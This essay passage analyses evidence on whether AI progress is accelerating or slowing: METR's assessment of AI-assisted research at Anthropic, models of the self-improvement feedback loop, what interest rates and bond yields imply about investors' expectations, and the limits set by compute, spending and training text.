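However, the records probably did not take equal effort, and they arrived very unevenly. As the contest matured, people may have become more willing to submit a gain of a few seconds, which would flatten the slope even if ideas were no harder to find. The rules also forbid most of what has helped leading companies, such as larger models, better text and RL. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that returns diminish on one fixed problem, but it can't show how many other problems are still worth working on. Even within those limits, progress continued after the twelfth record along a new, shallower line.

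### What METR found at Anthropic

If ideas are getting harder to find, companies can keep up the pace by putting in more research effort, and AI may now be supplying it. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, carried out over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff saw employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 people.

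METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is the trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the slope of this trend increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

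METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

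Outsiders can check the trend in AECI but not the reasons for attributing it to AI. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. So the 80% figure is an informed guess by people who saw the data.

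Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already reached an early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the doubling threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, rather than on observations of current models.

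### How much extra research a doubled pace requires

A doubled pace implies much more than twice as much research. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. If an index rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, doubling its pace requires effective compute to grow 2,500-fold (50 × 50) a year. Training compute still grows only fivefold, so methods must improve 500-fold, which is 2.7 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gets a similar figure of 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

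Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, two to three times the effort takes four to nine times the labour. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour has an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 0.75 would require only 2.5 to 4.3 times the labour, and an exponent of 0.25 would require 16 to 81 times.

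Diminishing returns then raise the requirement. Suppose AI made labour ten times as productive overnight and never improved again. Cumulative effort would at first grow much faster, but as the total grew, each year's work would become a smaller fraction of it, and progress would gradually return to its old pace. To stay at double speed, a company needs ever more help from AI. Cotra therefore puts the productivity gain currently required at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they are getting about a twelvefold gain from internal models.

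The two numbers agree well, but both are uncertain. People judge their own productivity poorly, and Cotra's figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A 500-fold yearly improvement in methods is also large enough to raise doubts about the starting point. Points on AECI may not correspond to a fixed multiple of effective compute. If so, METR's doubling would require less extra research than this calculation implies.

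### Other explanations for the speed-up

nostalgebraist doubts that AI is the cause at all. Nobody credited coding agents with the speed-up at OpenAI in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. People attributed it to RL on reasoning. Anthropic's later speed-up is visible even in the public ECI and was about as large, so it would be simpler to suppose that Anthropic scaled up the same kind of RL about a year later. If RL had doubled the pace of research and AI assistance had then doubled it again, some company should be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and none is.

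This account suggests another reason why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so for OpenAI it includes many months of progress after the speed-up. This makes the baseline faster and any later acceleration relative to it smaller.

The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so the account works only if the company waited several months before greatly increasing its RL. METR saw Anthropic's figures for RL and still attributed most of the present speed-up to AI. But METR also thought other factors had contributed in late 2025, so it and nostalgebraist may agree about how the speed-up began and disagree about what keeps it going.

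The steeper slope might also come partly from one unusually strong model. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. That jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the scores well. The figure became 1.69 after allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos. dprkay concluded that the pace had probably been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had reached double only recently. Two of the internal models on the chart also seem to be versions of public models released on the same dates, so the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

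METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute could still have jumped if Mythos was on the long-run trend and the smaller models around it were below it. Hiring may also have helped. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, one called hiring the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest.

All of these accounts agree that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, so none supports the claim that AI progress is slowing. They differ over what happens next, because the pace would keep rising only if AI's help kept growing. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI. The company's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, but improvement in its models' overall capabilities has not sped up again as it did in 2024, which fits nostalgebraist's account better than METR's.

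### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes three stages by which better AI leads to still better AI. More capable models supply more research labour. The extra labour increases total research effort, though a shortage of compute for experiments may limit the increase. The extra effort then produces more capable models.

The strengths of the stages multiply. Suppose r, the strength of the last stage, is 2 and research labour rises in proportion to efficiency. If effort rises only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's formula, the strength of the whole loop is 2 × 1 × 0.5, or 1. If r were 1.5, the loop's strength would be 0.75, and self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion.

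Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage, because about two years' worth of progress at the old pace seems to have produced far more research labour than he expected. He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Progress doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without it. But the doubling can't show whether a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, or whether finding the best new methods requires ever larger training runs.

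Davidson became a little more optimistic about the last stage, since some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come from sources other than extra research. Sceptics who accept the speed-up but deny that AI caused it have to explain it some other way. If hiring and experiment compute did not accelerate, the remaining explanation is that research has been more productive than expected, which would also strengthen the loop. He still thinks it "could go either way".

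Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 in the terms used here. Efficiency on a fixed stock of chips would then follow a slow power law. If the strength were 0.2 and came entirely from r, efficiency would grow with the fourth root of time, and each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before. Naam still expects progress to be very fast compared with nearly any other technology, because companies will keep adding chips and people, but he says he could be wrong.

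Naam's reasons, as Noah Smith (2026) summarises them in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no acceleration yet, but he was writing in September, before METR published scores for Anthropic's internal models. That part of his case is out of date unless the rise in AECI has some other cause.

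The size of Naam's gap also depends on the axes. The ECI is roughly a logarithm of effective compute. A loop with a strength of exactly 1 makes effective compute grow exponentially, which appears as a straight line on the ECI. Looking for a bend in the ECI could therefore miss a loop strong enough to sustain itself, although steady growth in chips and staff would also produce a straight line.

Percentage changes in the index are even less reliable. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10%, but if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same rise would have been 30%. A loop measured this way would look three times as strong even though the models were the same. Measuring efficiency directly avoids this problem but brings back the uncertainty about whether methods improve twofold or fiftyfold a year.

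Smith also describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would make an explosion less likely, but ideas can become harder to find while r stays well above 1, as with computer chips.

All of these estimates are based on past research done mostly by humans, and different ideas may be easy for AI to find. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where models have solved many problems through persistence and by combining ideas from separate fields. Companies mainly want to know whether a training method works, and they can test that without a new theory. Patel reports a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since others had already worked out the value of attention, its central component.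 If many such combinations remain undiscovered, AI could have plenty of easy discoveries to make where people have few left. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that agents are good at improving one number, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. More than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, and the process keeps getting more complicated. The essay's precedent for the present hopes is the great enthusiasm a few years ago for AutoML, software that searched for better network designs and settings.

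Adding more agents may not solve this problem. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of them in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Cotra similarly distinguishes between giving researchers more time and adding more researchers. The tenfold increase she infers is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten researchers work in parallel. Ten researchers can duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result, whereas one with more time can use each result to plan the next experiment. But even a researcher with ten times as much time would have to wait for a large training run to finish.

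## What markets reveal about the easy gains

How hard it is to find a better method depends partly on how many people have already looked, and few companies worked seriously on large language models until they could make money from them. *We have achieved noob gains in AI*, in which a doctoral student compared the field to a novice weightlifter, argued in 2022 that companies would spend only so much on services that earned nothing. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and such services began to earn a great deal.

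This history suggests another reason to expect a slowdown. Revenue, investment and asset prices are market signals that people use to find where gains are available. The argument is that easy gains from scale lay unused until language models earned money. Companies then saw where to look, brought in money and talent, and used up the easy gains within a few years. On this view, the burst of progress came from a one-time discovery that the technology is profitable, so extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

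### Whether the money came first

The dates only partly fit this story. In 2018, when hardly anyone sold language models, the compute used in the largest training runs was already growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its first very large language model, in 2020, when there was little market for it. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. So commercial success can't have started the burst, but it did keep it going, since companies would hardly have moved from training runs of $10 million to today's budgets without the prospect of revenue.

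The best ECI score rose by about one point in the year after GPT-4, while many companies were spending heavily to match it, and progress sped up in 2024. This timing also fits poorly with the argument, because if money quickly used up a fixed stock of easy gains, progress should have been fastest just after the money arrived. Data centres take a year or more to build, which may explain part of the delay. But the faster progress also coincided with reasoning models, a new method that the argument leaves out.

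### Known gains and unknown ones

Heavy investment shows at most that companies have taken the easy gains they know about. In a simple model, S is the stock of known but unused improvements, k is the share of S that companies use each year, and d is the amount that researchers add to S each year. Annual progress is then k × S, which settles at d in the long run, whatever the value of k.

Suppose the stock of easy gains is worth 100 points on some capability index, and each year companies use 10% of it while researchers find another 10 points. Progress stays at 10 points a year until a commercial success raises the share companies use to 50%.

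| Year after the success | Points gained if discovery stays the same | Points gained if discovery doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 | 20 | 28 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | 13 | 22 |
| Long run | 10 | 20 |

Extrapolating from year 1 would be badly wrong in both columns, so the argument is right that this kind of burst can't last. But it also assumes that the rate of discovery stays the same, so that progress returns to its old pace. That is a strong assumption, because companies spent much of the new money on researchers and experiments. How much discovery that spending buys depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured well.

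Investment could be a sign that gains remain, since companies normally spend where they expect a return. The people who set AI companies' budgets also know more than outsiders about unreleased models. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* discusses a model that uses these companies' capital spending to estimate the productivity boost they expect, which comes out at 170%. That figure is too high if the companies are overbuilding, or if each is spending to shut out its rivals in a race that only one can win.

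### Why easy gains can go unused

With so much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have already tried every obvious improvement. The idea comes from finance, where the efficient-market hypothesis holds that an asset's price reflects all public information about it, so investors can't expect to beat the market by trading on that information. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, a fact the government had kept secret.

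Research is a much less efficient market than the stock market. A trader who spots an underpriced share can buy it within seconds, which helps to correct the price, but a researcher who spots a neglected method has to persuade a company with thousands of chips to try it. Companies also keep their results secret, so a company may never hear of a method that works well at a rival, or may waste months on a method that a rival has already rejected.

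Large experiments are expensive, too. Suppose testing an idea at full scale costs $50 million and the idea has a one in ten chance of working. The test is worthwhile for a company only if success would earn it more than $500 million. If rivals would copy the method within months, the company might earn only $200 million, while customers and competitors gained billions. No company would then run the test, even though its expected benefit to everyone combined would exceed its cost.

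Companies also concentrate on tasks that are in demand and that a program can check. The weak results on open-ended research in METR's and Epoch AI's tests might mean that such work is hard for current methods, or that developers have put less effort into it, in which case easy gains may remain there. The available tools also influence what researchers work on, as Chau argued about chips. A reply to the student's post said that transformers were crowding out everything else. Another said that deep learning had been popular for only about ten years, which seemed too short a time to exhaust the easy discoveries.

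Scale is a good example of a gain that went unused before GPT-3. Google researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, and Google had far more money and chips than OpenAI. But OpenAI was the one to train a transformer with 175 billion parameters, and rivals took about a year to publish models of similar size. Many researchers at the time expected larger models to stop getting better, and a failed run would have cost millions of dollars, so the improvement was less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

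Reasoning models are harder to explain if markets find easy gains quickly, because AI companies already had plenty of money by then. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when a prompt gets them to write out their steps, but OpenAI did not release o1, which combined this with RL, until September 2024. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since the early models were too weak to benefit and OpenAI needed time to develop the method. But other companies had billions of dollars and models about as strong as GPT-4, and none of them released a reasoning model before OpenAI did. DeepSeek had a competing model within about three months of o1's release, which suggests that rivals had mainly lacked evidence that the approach would work.

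In both cases, a technical demonstration showed companies where to look, and the sales came later. This weakens the claim that prices reveal the easy gains, though it supports the idea that gains disappear quickly once somebody has revealed them. Another neglected method could therefore be within reach now without any sign of it in revenue or investment.

### What interest rates should do before explosive growth

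Investors also bet on the future of the whole economy. Chow and colleagues argued that if they expected AI to transform it soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to uneven consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, gives 31%.

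When σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much. For someone who spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year, a dollar next year is therefore worth only 77% of a dollar now, or 76% after discounting. They will lend a dollar only if they get back at least $1.31. Someone who expects to spend $51,000 next year will accept $1.03. If most people expect to be much richer, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the interest rate rises.

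Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, through ρ. A lender who sees a 10% chance that nobody will be alive next year wants about 11% more in return. High rates could therefore mean investors expect abundance or extinction.

Chow and colleagues put several forecasts into a version of this formula that allows for uncertainty. They assumed that transformative AI would raise growth to 30% a year or, with 15% probability, kill everyone. The table gives the effect on the real interest rate for 30-year loans.

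| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' historical data had exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting against government bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in that market alone.

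### Where rates stand in 2026

Real rates have risen since then but remain far below those levels. Ten-year TIPS, which are US government bonds that protect investors against inflation, yielded 2.95% in early December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). They yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Suppose expectations about AI caused the whole rise of 1.35 points, and growth would otherwise be 1.8% a year. With σ at 1, the rise would imply a chance of about 14% that 30% growth starts immediately and lasts for ten years, or about 18% that it starts in five years. Even the most generous reading therefore implies a chance of explosive growth within a few years that is well below 50%.

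AI probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and September came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler attributed much of the year's rise to higher expected short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Investors might expect higher short-term rates because of AI, but also because of central bank policy or government borrowing.

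Even if AI is raising real interest rates, the cause may be current spending on construction rather than expectations of future abundance. The economist Tyler Cowen has predicted that an AI boom would raise real rates for a long time because companies would need so much capital. A company that borrows to build a data centre pushes rates up whether or not its models turn out well. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) forecasts that AI will boost growth in the near term mainly through investment, and finds that estimates of its later effect on productivity vary widely.

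### Whether investors' beliefs would show up in rates

Low interest rates are weak evidence against short AI timelines if investors who believe in those timelines can't profit from that belief. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on transformative AI ties up an investor's money until the investor is dead or too rich for the gains to matter. It would make more sense for such an investor to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move the interest rate. A comment on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that no financial analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

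These objections are strongest if the change is sudden. If growth picked up over several years, rates would rise while money was still useful, and people who had bet on faster growth early would profit. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect a gradual boom than that they don't expect a sudden catastrophe.

Another objection is that interest rates might stay low even if investors expected a boom. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI only makes existing goods cheaper, people have less reason to save because they expect to have plenty later. But if it leads to new goods that people badly want, such as far better medicine, they may save more to afford them, which could keep rates low.

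Inequality could also reverse the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that such expectations could push rates up well before any breakthrough. But in Maresca's later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe loans falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. Those who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. Chow and colleagues had replied to a simpler version of this objection. They argued that rich people's preferences matter most in financial markets, and that growth of 30% could hardly leave everyone else behind.

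In March 2026, Halperin, one of the three economists behind the original argument, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can also look at how prices change when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

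They sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts for news of faster growth.

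To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For the good-news releases, a result this extreme from 15 trading days before to 15 after would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even allowing for the number of bonds they tested. In a second test, which shifted the yields in time relative to the releases, the figure was 3%. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 4% in the first test and 12% in the second, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

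The pattern held when any single release was left out, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. Sixteen of the dates fell in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, yet real yields are higher now than at the end of 2022, so either the falls were temporary or other events more than offset them.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including Maresca's account of inequality and the possibility that AI benefits wealthy people, who save much of the gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*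 that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, insurance against an American default should get cheaper around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

A follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), makes the result harder to interpret. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The two studies are reasonable evidence that investors think new models matter for the whole economy, but they don't establish whether investors expect the models to speed up growth.

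### Share prices, profit and technical progress

Share prices might seem a more natural place to look, and they have risen much more than interest rates. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, stood at about 26,900 in early December 2026, according to Lange, roughly two and a half times its level at the end of 2022. But a share price depends on interest rates as well as on expected profits. In a simple model,

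price = next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate of profit)

If profits grow 3% a year and investors discount them at 8%, a share is worth 20 times next year's profit. If AI raises profit growth to 5% but raises the discount rate to 12%, the share is worth only about 14 times next year's profit. This is why Chow and colleagues warn that even successful AI could lower share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in either the S&P 500 or the shares of the chip maker Nvidia around the releases they studied.

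Profit also depends on who can copy an improvement. When several companies can offer the same ability, competition passes most of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. Technical gains in efficiency can also hurt a company that sells chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, after investors noticed how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its models.

Profits can also grow without technical progress. If models stopped improving tomorrow, companies could still spend years finding uses for the ones they have. In 2025, AI companies' revenue far exceeded forecasts while most benchmark scores did not, so a jump in revenue is weak evidence that technical progress has sped up.

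Market prices are most useful for ruling out extreme expectations. Real rates near 3% are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in explosive growth within a few years, unless inequality or new goods are holding rates down. But technical progress too slow to produce such growth would barely affect rates. Today's rates could be consistent with either a steady ECI trend or a halving of its slope, because the link between ECI points and economic growth is so uncertain.

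Diminishing returns may even help chip makers. If each improvement takes ten times as many chips as the last and customers will still pay for it, Nvidia earns more as the returns get worse. Its share price would fall only when developers decided the next improvement was not worth buying.

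## How long compute can keep growing, and what forecasts follow

Developers can keep improving models through scale only while they can keep multiplying their inputs. In the worked example of the scaling law, the reducible loss fell by 7.7% every year because compute grew fivefold every year. If compute growth drops to twofold a year and nothing else changes, the loss falls by only 3.4% a year, and the progress that used to take one year takes log 5 / log 2, or about 2.3 years. The scaling law's exponent cancels out of the 2.3-year figure, so the figure is the same for steep and shallow scaling laws.

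### Growth from a rising share

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Outsiders have little data on closed models since early 2025, so the estimate mostly describes growth before then. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10^27 by November 2026, but no run of that size is publicly known.

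Related quantities have grown more slowly, according to Epoch AI's dashboard and its estimate of OpenAI's chips.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to match one year of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 1 year |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | 4-fold | 1.2 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide per quarter | 2.5-fold | 1.8 years |
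| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 4 years |

The quantity in each row can grow faster than the one below it only for a while. Training runs can grow faster than a company's stock of chips if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer. Runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects runs of more than nine months to be uneconomic, and developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it.

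A company can likewise outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

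Training also competes with paying customers for chips. Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

### Who pays for the growth

Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, has grown about 70% a year since early 2023. Multiplying this growth by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power bought, the same as the growth in chip sales. Spending shows no sign of slowing yet. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

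The cash these companies earn from their operations has grown only 23% a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending would exceed this cash at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. This happened sooner at both companies. Alphabet's free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's turned negative in the same quarter, and the company's shares fell 7% the day after it reported results (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

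Neither company is in trouble. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But when spending outgrows the cash from operations, the difference has to come from savings, borrowing or selling new shares, all of which are easier to exhaust than a growing income.

Analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending of $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. But 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026) attributes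 most of it to falling prices, which means expected compute fell by less than expected spending.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year. If spending then stays level, chips keep improving at the current rate, and nobody retires old ones, the stock grows 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and growth keeps slowing towards 1.5-fold a year. The twofold growth in the worked example is therefore about what the first year of level spending would bring.

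Forecasters badly underestimated AI spending in 2022, and they may be doing so again. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so revenue has roughly kept up with spending. If it continues to, revenue can largely fund the growth in compute.

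Fourfold annual growth in compute would be harder for the whole industry to sustain than for the leading developers alone. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading developers can no longer take chips from others, that spending would have to more than double every year to keep up fourfold growth. Three doublings would bring it to about 8% of today's output, which is plausible only if AI is by then making the world economy grow much faster.

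### Chips, power and waiting

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits on energy, chips or data. That is far less than the increase of about 3,000-fold that the report says would result from continuing the trend to 2030. A 125-fold increase equals three years of fivefold annual growth, or only 3.3-fold a year when spread over the four years from early 2026.

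Its technical supplement is more optimistic about chips, and finds that production could support runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Earlier work by Epoch AI put the range at 5,000 to 300,000 times. These estimates are too wide for a forecaster to tell whether chips will run short before money does.

Chip supply has also grown partly because manufacturers turned existing factories over to AI. They could do this because the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips together, rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When manufacturers run out of factories to convert, they will have to build new ones, which takes three to five years.

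Power looks less limiting. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and think planned American construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Delays matter more than a shortage, because a data centre that opens a year late slows growth even if it reaches its full size.

In 2025, Epoch AI based a forecast on how long it takes to add compute. Renting $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying $1 billion worth takes about six months. A data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, and an investment of $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Lead times therefore lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Since investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much larger one, longer lead times slow growth even when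 money is available. OpenAI's compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have become a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI forecast that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

The slowdown has not happened yet. OpenAI's compute spending is now growing threefold a year, faster than when Epoch AI made the forecast. One reason is that a company can avoid the wait by renting what another has built, as Anthropic did with the whole of xAI's first Colossus data centre. The industry as a whole can't do this, so long lead times should affect worldwide chip sales first. Growth in those sales fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

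The largest data centres are another early indicator. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and now equals 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. At that pace it should reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so another company would have to build a larger site to keep the record on trend.

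### The stock of human text

Spending more money can't increase the amount of text that people have already written. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that training sets are approaching this limit. The developers of two open models released in 2025 disclosed training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens, so the limit depends heavily on what counts as high quality.

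Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates how much text larger runs would need. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov thinks the best ratio for these models may be 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 4 × 10^27 operations would then need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 would need 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit. Even a set of 100 trillion tokens would have to be repeated 14 times for the larger run.

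A commenter doubted that even new text would help much, since ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more than a few hundred would. Another answered that large collections still help because they contain more examples of rare things.

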